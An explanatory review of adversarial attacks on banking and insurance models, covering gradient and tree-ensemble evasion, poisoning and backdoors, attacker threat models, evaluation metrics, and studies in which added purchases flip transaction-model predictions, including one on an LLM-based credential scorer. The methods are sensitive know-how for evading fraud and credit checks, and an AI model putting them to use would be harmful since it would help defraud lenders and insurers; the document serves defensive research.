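# Adversarial robustness of transaction-sequence and tabular models in banking and insurance

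## The models, the records and the ways to attack them

Banks and insurers use machine-learning models to decide whom to lend to, which card payments to stop and what to charge for a policy, and to predict which customers may soon leave. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which such a model still gives the right output after somebody has altered its input or training data to mislead it. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong output. Most of the early work concerned images, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier name the wrong object. Financial records differ from images because their fields have fixed meanings, many fields take only a few values, and the person who would profit from a wrong score can usually change only some of the fields.

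### Two kinds of record

One kind of input is a client's payment history. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, treat each transaction as a triple: a merchant category code (a number for the type of business), an amount and a time. An invented client might look like this:

| Merchant category code | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
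| 5411 (grocery store) | 42.10 | 3 March, 18:05 |
| 6011 (cash machine) | 100.00 | 4 March, 08:40 |
| 5912 (drug store) | 12.75 | 9 March, 12:20 |

The time between rows in a transaction history varies, unlike in an ordinary time series with one reading per hour or day. Neighbouring rows also constrain each other much less than neighbouring words in a sentence, so an odd purchase rarely stands out the way a grammatical error does. The four datasets that Fursov and colleagues used average between about 43 and 268 transactions per client, with 187 to 409 distinct codes. In *Designing an attack-defense game*, Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023) released a dataset that adds a currency field and has about 1,000 codes and at least 300 transactions for every client.

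The other kind is a row in a table. A loan application, again invented:

| Field | Value | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 10,000 | number |
| Term | 36 months | category |
| Yearly interest rate | 12% | number |
| Monthly instalment | 332.14 | number, fixed by the three fields above |
| Purpose | debt consolidation | category |
| Yearly income | 48,000 | number, reported by the applicant |
| Open credit accounts | 5 | number, from a credit bureau |
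| All credit accounts, open or closed | 11 | number, from a credit bureau |

The order of the fields in a tabular record has no meaning, but their values depend on one another. A loan's instalment follows from its amount, term and interest rate, and nobody can have more open accounts than accounts in total. Rules like these, which every valid record satisfies, are called domain constraints.

Banks use payment histories to predict default (the client stops repaying a loan) and churn (the client leaves the bank). They use tables to predict default and to detect card fraud, where each row describes one payment. All these models sort cases into two classes. Insurers more often need a number, such as the expected size of a claim or the premium that should cover it. An attack on a pricing model can therefore succeed by changing the output by a few per cent, without flipping any label.

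### From record to score

A recurrent neural network processes a history one transaction at a time. Each merchant code has an embedding, a short list of numbers learned in training. The network joins this embedding to the amount and the time to form a vector e_t, then combines e_t with h_{t−1}, a running summary of the earlier transactions, to get the new summary h_t = g(h_{t−1}, e_t). After the last transaction, a final layer turns the summary into a probability, s = σ(w·h_T + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Zaytsev and colleagues used for default prediction, is a version of g with learned gates that control how much of the old summary is kept at each step. Clients create part of this input when they buy things, so an attacker can try to change the model's output by adding transactions.

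A network for tables takes the whole row at once. The bank first rescales each number by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. It also replaces each category with a one-hot block, which has one column per possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. This encoding expands the loan table in *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) from 63 columns to 188. The paper's network passes the row through two hidden layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and sets negative results to zero. A final weighted sum gives the probability of default or fraud.

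*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) describes the general form of tree ensembles, which include gradient-boosted trees. Each node of a tree compares one field with a threshold, and the results lead down to a leaf that holds a number. The model adds up the numbers from all its trees and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. In boosting, training adds trees one at a time, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

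Suppose one tree gives +0.6 for an income below 40,000 and −0.4 otherwise, and a second gives +0.5 for more than eight open accounts and −0.3 otherwise. The applicant above scores −0.4 − 0.3 = −0.7, a good risk. With an income of 40,001 the score would be the same, but with 39,999 it would jump to +0.3, a bad risk. Real ensembles have hundreds of trees, but their scores still change in jumps. Zeng and colleagues included XGBoost, a popular implementation, because boosted trees are still common in production fraud detection, and a test restricted to neural networks would miss many of the models banks use.

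### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a vocabulary for attacks on such models. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), divides attacks first by the stage at which they happen. An evasion attack alters the input at decision time without changing the model. A poisoning attack inserts or alters training data so that training produces a faulty model.

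An attacker can use poisoning to make a model worse on all records or only on a few chosen ones. Routine performance checks tend to reveal general damage. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally unless a record contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The attacker plants training records that carry the trigger, and the trained model then gives the attacker's preferred output whenever an input contains it. In a table, the trigger might be an unusual but legal combination of field values. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and inputs at decision time, though someone who controls the training code can also plant one.

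Poisoning is easiest when the attacker can write false labels into the training set. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies records but someone else labels them. A lender takes its labels from repayment history, so an outsider trying to poison a default model would mostly be limited to clean-label poisoning, while an employee with database access could falsify the labels directly.

### The gradient-sign step

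The standard evasion method for neural networks comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training a network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss L, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the list of rates at which L changes as each input field changes. The formula uses only the sign of each rate and moves every field by the same amount, ε, in the harmful direction. This ε is the perturbation budget, the most the attack may change an input.

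For logistic regression, the simplest scoring model, the step is exact, meaning that no other change within the budget does more harm. An example model uses three rescaled fields (income, debt burden and loan amount) with weights −0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 and a constant of −0.3. An applicant who will default has the values −0.5, 0.4 and 0. The weighted sum is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.3, which gives a default probability of 57%. With ε = 0.25, the attack raises income to −0.25 and lowers debt burden to 0.15 and loan amount to −0.25. The sum falls to −0.2 and the probability to 45%, so a lender with a 50% cut-off now approves the loan.

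The total shift was 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.7) = 0.5. In general, the shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so it grows with the number of fields even though each field changes by the same amount. Thirty fields with weights of similar size would give a shift of 5, enough to overturn almost any score. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise mainly because models behave almost linearly, so many small changes add up to a large one. In their demonstration on images of handwritten digits, a logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% before the step and 99% after it. A loan application with eight fields, of which the applicant controls three, gives an attacker much less room to shift the score than an image with several hundred pixels.

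Deep networks are only roughly linear, so a single large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α·sign(∇L))

After each step of size α, the projection Π moves the point to the nearest allowed one. If the budget permits a change of ε per field, Π clips each field to within ε of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from up to 100,000 random starting points around a single image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD became the usual attack for testing robustness. The evidence came from two image datasets in which every field varies continuously, so it does not establish how thorough PGD is on a loan table.

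The same work introduced the common form of adversarial training, the defence that appears most often in this field. In each round, the defender attacks the current model, then trains it on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few defences that have held up, though it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### Why categories and trees need something else

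Neither formula works directly on a category. A sign step on the one-hot block for loan purpose can turn (1, 0, 0) into (0.9, 0.1, −0.1), which would mean nine-tenths debt consolidation, one-tenth car purchase and minus one-tenth holiday, a record no application form can produce. With merchant codes, the network uses the code only to look up an embedding, so there is no gradient with respect to the code itself. Fursov and colleagues took the gradient step on the embedding and then chose the real code whose embedding was closest to the result. This rounding can lose part of what the step gained.

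The formulas also fail on trees, because the score is flat between thresholds, so the gradient is zero and the step changes nothing. At a threshold the score jumps and no gradient exists. Zeng and colleagues therefore discard the results of gradient attacks on XGBoost and evaluate it with attacks that only query the model.

Tree ensembles can be attacked even where their gradient is zero. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search for the smallest successful change as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Some variables record whether each threshold comparison holds, others mark the active leaf in each tree, and constraints keep them consistent. For example, if income is below 30,000, it must also be below 40,000. A standard solver then finds the nearest record with a different label. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on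 every instance, and the tools that *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) compares therefore run with a time limit. Kantchelian and colleagues still obtained acceptable running times on common models. On digit recognition, tree ensembles needed smaller changes than any other model they tried, including a neural network. This result may not carry over to loan data, but it shows that trees are not safe just because gradient attacks fail on them.

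### Four questions about the attacker

An attack result means little without a threat model, which describes the attacker. For financial records, it is enough to specify what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three goals an attacker may have: making the system unusable, forcing wrong outputs (an integrity violation) or extracting private information. Nearly every robustness case in banking and insurance is an integrity violation.

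Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters, while a black-box attacker can see at most its outputs. A gray-box attacker knows something in between, and may know which fields the model uses but not its parameters. An attacker without white-box access can train a substitute model to imitate the target, prepare the attack on the substitute and rely on transfer, the tendency of an attack on one model to work on another. White-box tests assume more knowledge than most criminals have because they are meant to measure the worst case.

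The NIST vocabulary lists six attacker capabilities: control over training data, control over the model, control over inputs at decision time, control over source code, the ability to send queries, and a "label limit" for attackers who cannot set labels. Finance needs a finer division, by field. Zeng and colleagues observe that an adversary may influence self-reported fields and payment details but cannot freely rewrite credit-bureau records or the bank's internal risk scores. Fields the attacker can influence are called mutable features. A feasible attack changes only these features, and the altered input still satisfies every domain constraint.

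The NIST classification has no separate heading for what the attacker spends, though spending may matter most in finance. Kantchelian and colleagues noted that the distance between the original and altered record can represent the attacker's cost. Counting changed fields suits an attacker who pays per change, and the count can weight each field differently. Limiting the largest single change, as gradient attacks usually do, suits images better than financial data. Zaytsev and colleagues counted changed transactions, the natural unit for payment histories, and allowed at most ten per client, with amounts inside the usual range for the merchant code.

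Plausible answers for four attackers look like this. A particular bank or insurer would have to correct them for its own systems.

| Attacker | Wants | Knows | Can change | Can spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower | a lower default score | the decision, perhaps the reasons for a refusal | self-reported fields, the requested loan, recent account activity | purchases and time, under the risk of discovery |
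| Payment fraudster | a stolen-card payment that passes | which earlier attempts the bank approved | amount, time and merchant of each new payment | a limited supply of cards, and income lost by keeping payments small |
| Policyholder | a lower premium or a larger payout | the quotes that different answers produce | declared facts and the account of a claim | time, and the risk of losing cover |
| Insider | a free pass for chosen records, or general damage | often the fields and code, sometimes the whole model | training data, labels, possibly code | little money, but a job and the risk of prosecution |

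The attacker's position determines which experiments are relevant. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per successful attack. Somebody filling in an online quote form could conceivably send a fair number of queries, but a borrower who applied for hundreds of loans would attract attention long before the search ended. A borrower could more realistically develop the attack on a substitute model and transfer it to the lender's. Only an insider is well placed to plant a backdoor, and they would still need to present the trigger later, through an accomplice or an application of their own.

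Real attackers may also use cruder methods than any of these. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

### Measuring damage when fraud is rare

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is a poor measure of how far an attack degrades a fraud model, because fraudulent payments are too rare to affect it much. Suppose 20 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, close to the 0.17% in the card dataset that Zeng and colleagues used. A model that flags nothing is right 9,980 times, an accuracy of 99.8%. A second model flags 100 payments and catches 15 of the frauds. It makes 85 false alarms and misses 5 frauds, so its accuracy is only 99.1%, even though the first model catches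 no fraud at all.

If an attacker disguises those 15 frauds so that the second model misses them all, its recall (the share of frauds it catches) drops from 75% to zero. Its precision (the share of flagged payments that are frauds) drops from 15% to zero. Accuracy falls only from 99.1% to 98.95%, so a report that gave accuracy alone would hide the model's failure to catch any fraud.

Recall and precision depend on where the bank sets its alarm threshold, while ROC AUC and PR-AUC cover all thresholds. ROC AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate cases that the model flags. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. It is often computed by setting the threshold at each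 positive case's score in turn and averaging the resulting precision values.

An example with six payments shows how ROC AUC and PR-AUC are calculated. Two frauds score 0.9 and 0.4, and four legitimate payments score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The fraud scores higher in seven of the eight pairs of one fraud and one legitimate payment, so ROC AUC is 0.875. When the payments are ranked from highest to lowest score, precision is 1 at the first fraud and 2/3 at the second, so PR-AUC, the average of the two, is 0.83. If an attack lowers the first fraud's score to 0.05, PR-AUC falls to 0.42 and ROC AUC falls to 0.375, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from a random ranking.

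Researchers disagree about which measure to prefer. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued for precision and recall when positives are rare. For example, the second model above raises 85 false alarms, which are under 1% of legitimate payments and look excellent on a ROC curve, but make up 85% of the investigators' workload. Zeng and colleagues chose PR-AUC for similar reasons.

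McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the general rule in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They proved that correcting any pair of neighbouring cases ranked in the wrong order raises ROC AUC by the same amount, while PR-AUC rises more if the pair is near the top of the list. They argue that the choice of metric should depend on how the score will be used, not on rarity alone. They also showed that PR-AUC can favour improvements for groups with a higher base rate at the expense of other groups, which is awkward in lending.

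Their argument is convincing, but PR-AUC still suits a fraud team that can investigate only the highest-scoring payments. It is less suitable where a missed case costs far more than a false alarm, as with a large loan that defaults. The positives that an attacker has pushed far down the ranking matter most in that setting, and PR-AUC barely changes whether such a case is ranked in the middle or at the bottom. It is therefore better for a robustness test to report both metrics.

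PR-AUC also needs to be reported with the base rate, which is the share of positives in the data. Saito and Rehmsmeier explain that a random ranking has a PR-AUC equal to that share, whereas its ROC AUC is always 0.5. The four datasets of Zeng and colleagues have 0.17%, 0.6%, 3.5% and 20% positives, so a PR-AUC of 0.20 is more than a hundred times the chance level on the first dataset and equal to it on the last.

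## Fooling a transaction model by adding purchases

A client cannot insert backdated purchases into the payment history that a bank uses to score them, or delete old ones, but can add a new one at the end by buying something. An attack that respects this limit is append-only. Fursov and colleagues, from the Moscow research university Skoltech and the AI laboratory of the Russian bank Sber, focused on append-only attacks in their 2021 study. To their knowledge, nobody had examined such attacks on financial transactions before.

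They also tested attacks that replace transactions in the middle of a history. The attacker would have to be able to rewrite the bank's records, so an insider is a more plausible attacker than a client. But an insider with that much access might prefer to plant a backdoor in the training data.

### Choosing what to buy

In the main experiments, the attacker has black-box access to the target model, cannot see its scores, and relies on a substitute model. Fursov and colleagues used 65% of each dataset for the target and the remaining 35% for the substitute. The attacker looks for purchases that change the substitute's prediction, then adds them to the history that the target will score.

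It is generous to assume that an attacker has a third of a bank's labelled histories. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a study of attacks on card-fraud detection, points out that substitute-model attacks need transactions resembling the target's training data, which may limit how many people can mount them. A former employee or the buyer of a leaked database is more likely to have such data than an ordinary borrower.

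One family of attacks applies the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the sign step from the previous section, to a merchant code's embedding and then rounds the result to the nearest real code. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers: (0.4, 0.3) for a drug store, (0.1, 0.2) for a grocery store and (0.9, −0.3) for a cash machine. The attacker has provisionally added a drug-store purchase, and the substitute's loss grows when the first number rises or the second falls. A step with ε = 0.3 moves the embedding to (0.7, 0). This point is closer to the cash machine (distance 0.36) than to the drug store (0.42), so the attacker replaces the drug-store purchase with a cash withdrawal. A step with ε = 0.1 would move it only to (0.5, 0.2), which is still nearest to the drug store, so the purchase would stay the same.

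The basic method replaces the codes of randomly chosen transactions in the history this way, one at a time. Fursov and colleagues allowed 30 steps with ε = 1. Their append-only version, Concat FGSM, adds a few random transactions to the end of the history and applies the steps only to those. The attacker can finalize each new purchase before adding the next, or add several placeholders and adjust them together. The default was four added purchases, or six for the credit-scoring data. Another variant, LM FGSM, accepts a code only if a language model trained on payment histories scores it as plausible enough in context.

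The other family, Sampling Fool, needs no gradient. It uses a masked language model, a network that learns to fill in hidden items, here transactions, from the items around them. The attacker hides some positions in a client's history, draws replacements from the probabilities that the language model assigns, and repeats this to get 100 candidate histories (the paper's appendix gives 200). The attacker then keeps the candidate that does the most damage to the substitute model's prediction. Raising a setting called temperature makes unusual purchases come up more often in the draws. Fursov and colleagues set it to 2, at which a code nine times as likely as another becomes only three times as likely.

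Concat Sampling Fool does the same with new positions, usually two, added at the end of the sequence. A sequential version adds purchases one at a time, each time keeping the one that most reduces the probability the substitute model assigns to the correct class. In all these attacks, the amount matters less than the code. Fursov and colleagues sorted amounts into 100 bins, and the gradient attacks draw a bin at random within an overall spending limit.

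### Four datasets and three networks

The histories came from three financial institutions. Two of the four tasks ask for the client's age group.

| Dataset | Task | Average length of history | Merchant codes | GRU accuracy before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | age group, four classes | 86 | 187 | 56.2% |
| Age 2 | age group, four classes | 42.5 | 409 | 66.3% |
| Client leaving | churn | 48.4 | 344 | 67.2% |
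| Scoring | default on consumer credit | 268 | 400 | 86.2% |

Some of the published statistics are inconsistent. The scoring data reportedly contain 3.1 million transactions from 332,216 clients, which is about nine per client, not the published 268. The paper's table also omits the share of clients who defaulted. If it was 14%, a model that predicted repayment for everyone would be about as accurate as the GRU.

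Besides the GRU, Fursov and colleagues trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM) and a convolutional neural network (CNN). The LSTM is an older type of network, similar to the GRU, that also processes transactions in order. The CNN slides the same small filters along the history, so it treats a pattern in much the same way wherever it occurs. The three target models were about equally accurate, differing by at most four percentage points on any dataset.

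### What counts as a changed prediction

Fursov and colleagues altered 1,000 test histories per attack and reported four metrics:

- Word error rate, a name borrowed from speech recognition, is the number of transactions inserted, deleted or replaced. For an append-only attack it equals the number of added purchases.
- Adversarial accuracy is, according to the paper's text, the share of clients whom the target classifies correctly after the attack.
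- Probability difference is the average fall in the target's confidence.
- Normalised accuracy drop gives each history 1 divided by its word error rate if the predicted label changed and 0 if it did not, and averages the results.

The description of adversarial accuracy does not match its formula, which is

AA = (1/N) Σ 1{C(x_i) = C(x̃_i)}

Here C(x_i) is the label the target predicts for the original history, C(x̃_i) is its label for the altered one, and the expression after the sum is 1 if they agree. The formula doesn't use the true label, so AA is the share of predictions that stay the same, right or wrong, and 1 − AA is the share that change.

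The difference is large when a model makes many mistakes. On Age 1, where the model had been right for 56% of clients, Concat FGSM gave an adversarial accuracy of 0.47. Under the formula, this means the attack changed the model's label for more than half the clients, whereas reading 0.47 as ordinary accuracy would suggest a loss of only nine points.

We can check which reading is correct using the published tables. When an attack adds the same number of purchases to every history, multiplying the normalised accuracy drop by that number gives the share of changed predictions. This should be close to 1 − AA if the formula describes what the researchers computed.

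| Append-only attack, black-box | Normalised drop × purchases | 1 − AA |
|---|---|---|
| Age 1, sampling | 0.26 × 2 = 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Age 1, gradient | 0.13 × 4 = 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Age 2, gradient | 0.20 × 4 = 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Client leaving, sampling | 0.19 × 2 = 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Scoring, gradient | 0.10 × 6 = 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Age 2, sequential sampling | 0.39 × 2 = 0.78 | 0.88 |

The first four rows agree almost exactly, and rounding accounts for most of the gap in the fifth. Only the last row clearly disagrees, so one of its two published figures is probably wrong. The churn results also suggest that adversarial accuracy measures the share of labels an attack leaves unchanged. Sampling Fool left an adversarial accuracy of 0.69, slightly above the model's accuracy of 0.672 before the attack. The attack is unlikely to have made the model more accurate, but it could easily have left 69% of the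 labels unchanged.

### Does a couple of purchases fool the model?

Fursov and colleagues state that changing an average of no more than two transactions fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, repeats the figure for black-box attacks in general. Results for the append-only attacks are more mixed, as measured by the share of predictions changed with a GRU as both substitute and target. The sampling attack added two purchases and the gradient attack added four, except on the scoring data, where both added six.

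| Dataset | Sampling, black-box | Gradient, black-box | Gradient, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 51% | 53% | 100% |
| Age 2 | 75% | 81% | 95% |
| Client leaving | 38% | 54% | 65% |
| Scoring | 27% | 56% | 86% |

The claim roughly fits Age 2. Even there, only one black-box attack, sequential sampling, changed more than 80% of predictions with two added purchases, and its two published figures disagree (88% and 78%). Concat FGSM needed four purchases to pass 80%. On Age 1, no black-box attack using one GRU to attack another changed more than 55% of predictions, regardless of what it altered. A CNN target was far easier to fool with added purchases. On the scoring data, the best result was 56% with six purchases.

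With white-box access, an attacker could change practically every prediction on both age datasets by replacing about 2.5 transactions on average. Append-only attacks also did much better with white-box access than with black-box access on Age 1 and the scoring data. The sampling attack gained less, and on the scoring data it changed fewer labels with white-box access than without it (20% against 27%). This suggests that its search was too limited to use the extra information.

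Concat FGSM changed 81% of the labels on Age 2, but the target model's confidence fell by only seven percentage points on average. Many of those clients were probably borderline cases between two age groups, which may partly explain the high rate. Fursov and colleagues also report that the attacks work best on such cases.

The length of the history also matters. Among the churn clients, divided into five groups by number of transactions, those with longer histories needed more added purchases before the label changed. This helps lenders that use long histories, and it may help explain why the scoring model was harder to attack.

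None of the attack tables reports results for purchases chosen at random. Without them, it is hard to tell how much of a 50% success rate comes from the attack's choice of purchases and how much from a model whose prediction would change after any four unfamiliar purchases.

### When the substitute has a different architecture

An outsider is unlikely to know which kind of network the bank uses. Fursov and colleagues tested two pairs of mismatched networks and reported that attacks were markedly weaker with the first pair, but the Concat FGSM results support this on only half the datasets.

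| Dataset | GRU substitute, GRU target | CNN substitute, LSTM target | GRU substitute, CNN target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 53% | 70% | 98% |
| Age 2 | 81% | 20% | not reported |
| Client leaving | 54% | 57% | 47% |
| Scoring | 56% | 36% | 50% |

With a CNN substitute and an LSTM target, the attack collapsed on Age 2 and weakened on scoring, but it was about as strong on churn and stronger on Age 1. Both the substitute and the target changed in this comparison, so an LSTM could be easier to fool than a GRU on Age 1, whatever substitute the attacker trained.

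Fursov and colleagues conjecture that added purchases still work because recurrent networks give more weight to the end of a history. That cannot be the full explanation, since the CNN does not weight the end more heavily and was the easiest target on Age 1. A CNN that reacts strongly to one unusual code will also react to it at the end. Keeping the architecture secret is an unreliable defence for a bank, because it reduced the damage a great deal on one dataset and not at all on another.

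### Cheap purchases

An attack would be impractical if the added purchases had to be expensive. Fursov and colleagues tested this on Age 1 by using Concat FGSM to add a single purchase under spending limits from 300 to 100,000 (their table does not name the currency). The attack changed 91% of predictions with a limit of 300, 80% with a limit of 1,000 and 99% with a limit of 5,000. They conclude that the amount makes no difference and that the model relies mostly on the merchant code.

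The paper does not specify what access the attacker had in this test. One added purchase changed 80% to 99% of predictions, which is very unlikely in the standard black-box setting, where four purchases changed 53%. The figures look much closer to the white-box result of 100%. They would also fit an attack on a CNN using a GRU as the substitute, but the GRU was the usual target in the study. The test is safest to treat as evidence about a well-informed attacker.

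The rates also vary by 19 points, with the lowest at a mid-range budget, so "no difference" is a little too strong. Still, the smallest budget worked nearly as well as the largest, and a network trained on merchant codes would plausibly react to a cheap purchase at an unusual shop. The same may not hold for default prediction, since a lender has good reason to care about amounts.

### Training against the attacks

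Adversarial training worked well against the attacks that Fursov and colleagues included in training. They added altered histories with correct labels to the training set and continued training the GRU. In results averaged over ten runs on Age 2, about 15,000 such examples were enough to stop most attacks from changing many labels. Sampling Fool still sometimes succeeded, but less often than before.

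Each result concerns only the attack that supplied the training examples, and the defence may not hold against others. Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes*, attacked models that predict the type and time of the next event in a sequence. On data from the shopping site Taobao, a white-box PGD attack cut the model's accuracy on event types from 43.7% to 18.4%. After adversarial training with PGD, the same attack only reduced accuracy from 46.3% to 42.0%, but the researchers' own attack, which the training had not included, still reduced it to 18.6%.

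The PERMTPP attack reorders past events and shifts their times. A bank client cannot do this, so the result does not describe a threat from borrowers. It does show that a sequence model can withstand one attack and fail against another. It also confirms that transfer between models varies a great deal. On a health dataset, PERMTPP lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 42.6% with white-box access but only to 61.7% in the black-box setting. The black-box attacker's model had the same architecture and training data as the target and differed only in its random seed.

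### Detecting added purchases

The other defence is a second model that detects altered histories so that the bank can set them aside. Fursov and colleagues trained a GRU for this on equal numbers of genuine and altered histories, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Attack | Age 1 | Age 2 | Client leaving | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, appended | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 100% |
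| Sampling, appended | 99.8% | 98.6% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Gradient, replacing | 49.3% | 94.6% | 80.0% | 95.3% |
| Sampling, replacing | 50.0% | 62.3% | 66.1% | 42.2% |

The detector was nearly perfect on both append-only attacks but close to chance on Sampling Fool, which replaces transactions throughout the history. Fursov and colleagues emphasise that sampling attacks are hard to defend against. For a bank worried about its clients, however, the append-only attacks in the first two rows are the relevant ones, because no client can replace past transactions.

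The appended gradient attack, Concat FGSM, stood out because it repeatedly added the few codes that most changed the substitute model's output, regardless of what people buy. On Age 1 it used 8% of the available codes, about 15 of 187. Only 11% of the codes it added had appeared in the client's own history, compared with 80% for Sampling Fool. Its perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a history low probability, was 17.8, against 7.5 for codes picked uniformly at random.

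This does not explain why the detector also caught appended samples, which had a perplexity of only 6.0. Their position may have made them easier to detect, because judging only the last two transactions is much easier than finding thirteen replacements scattered over a history of 86.

Before relying on these numbers, a bank would need to consider the base rate, as with rare fraud. If only one client in 1,000 had added misleading purchases, about ten out of eleven alarms from a detector that is right 99% of the time would be false. A bank could accept that if an alarm only led to a closer look, but not if it led to a refusal.

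The study also did not test the detector against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows that a detector exists. Such an attacker could build a similar detector and search for purchases that fool the transaction model and also avoid detection. This would probably make the search harder and the purchases more ordinary. It is unknown how effective the attack would remain, and testing this would be the most useful follow-up to the study.

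### Who gains from a changed label?

Half of the evidence comes from models that predict a client's age. Banks may use such models for marketing, but few clients would spend money to change their predicted age. Age groups stand in here for labels that people do want to change. Using age seems to exaggerate the danger, because the attacks were strongest on an age dataset and weaker on churn and default, which banks have more reason to protect.

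Even for default, the metric counts changes in both directions, but a borrower benefits only when the prediction changes from "will default" to "will repay". Suppose the scoring model labelled 15% of clients as future defaulters. If Concat FGSM had changed the prediction for all of them, that would account for 15 of the 56 percentage points of changed predictions. The other 41 points would be clients whose predictions changed from "will repay" to "will default". The attack might therefore help dishonest borrowers considerably, slightly or not at all, and the published tables do not show which. A separate success rate for clients whom the model would have refused would answer the question.

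The append-only experiments also all place the misleading purchases at the end of the history. A real client who makes them on Monday and applies for a loan on Friday will probably buy groceries in between. The experiments do not measure how quickly the effect fades as ordinary purchases follow, and in a recurrent network it might fade fast.

### Later attacks on event sequences

The closest successor in method, *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026), comes from outside banking. It uses a large language model to read a person's authenticated Amazon history and certify, on a ten-point scale, how much that person knows about electronics. The append-only rule applies here too, so someone who wants a misleading certificate can only add real purchases. *πCreds* defines the cost of an attack as the total dollar price of the added items, or as infinite if the attacker would have to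 alter the earlier history.

The search starts with copies of the cheapest candidate item and repeatedly swaps in others that move the score from the open-source model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further from a reference score. The reference is the nearest of three scores from leading commercial models. The average distance was 0.45 points without an attack and 1.24 points after $20 of purchases, but rose only to 1.75 points after $100. Small sums had a visible effect on histories that had 20 transactions worth $550 on average. Adding a single purchase was generally most effective.

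This result, from a very different kind of model, agrees with Fursov and colleagues' finding that adding cheap purchases can be enough to fool a model. It also has the same weakness, because the distance counts scores that are too low as well as too high. Breckenridge and colleagues had white-box access but describe their search as simple, so a better search could do more damage.

They also suggest that banks could ignore transactions newer than some threshold, which would force an attacker to plan purchases well in advance, but they did not test this. A lender could probably ignore the last few weeks of a long history, but a fraud detector could not, because it has to classify the newest payment.

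Another possible defence is to give the model information about other clients. *Looking around you* (Sokerin, Kovaleva et al., 2025) combines a summary of each client's history with a weighted average of other clients' summaries at the same point in time. The method was mainly meant to improve prediction, but it also limits the effect of added purchases, which change the client's own summary and leave the average of the others unchanged. Under a Concat FGSM attack, a churn model's ROC AUC fell less with this context than without it.

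The gain is encouraging but needs a stronger test. To obtain gradients, Sokerin and colleagues had to replace the boosted trees that normally make the final prediction with a small neural network, so they did not test the version with trees. They also found that, for step sizes below 50, the gradient attack left the randomly chosen merchant codes unchanged, as in the earlier example where the step from the drug store was too short to reach the cash machine. The attack was then no better than adding random purchases, and an evaluator who picked such a step size would wrongly conclude that the model was robust. Comparing every attack with random additions would expose the mistake.

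Researchers have begun to study payment networks as well as individual histories. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) tests an attack that changes only the receiving account of a transfer. The attacker has white-box access to a model that detects money laundering from the links between accounts. In one version, the attacker could redirect any transaction. On two datasets, the adversarially trained model then had a lower PR-AUC than the ordinary one until the attacker had redirected more than 2% of transactions.

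The models that banks and payment companies use have changed since 2021. *TREASURE* (2025) describes a Visa payment model built on the Transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and reports that GRUs did worse on its transaction data. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with about 7 billion parameters that combines payment sequences, tables and links between accounts. In a four-month trial on Ant International's payment platform, it reduced the loss rate by 38% compared with the XGBoost system in use.

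Older networks are still relevant, as Sokerin and colleagues found that neither LSTMs nor Transformers were consistently better on their datasets. But a success rate measured on a small GRU does not necessarily hold for a system like Ant's, because a client who adds four purchases changes only part of what that model processes. The append-only experiments described here did not test a system of that kind.

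## A tournament between attackers and defenders of a credit-default model

In the studies described so far, the same researchers wrote both the attacks and the defences. In the Data Fusion Contest, a machine-learning competition held in early 2023, rival teams wrote them. Zaytsev and colleagues, including the attack-track winner Alexander Dudin, released the data and later tested the leading attacks against the leading defences. They also measured the effect of random changes, which the append-only experiments had not done.

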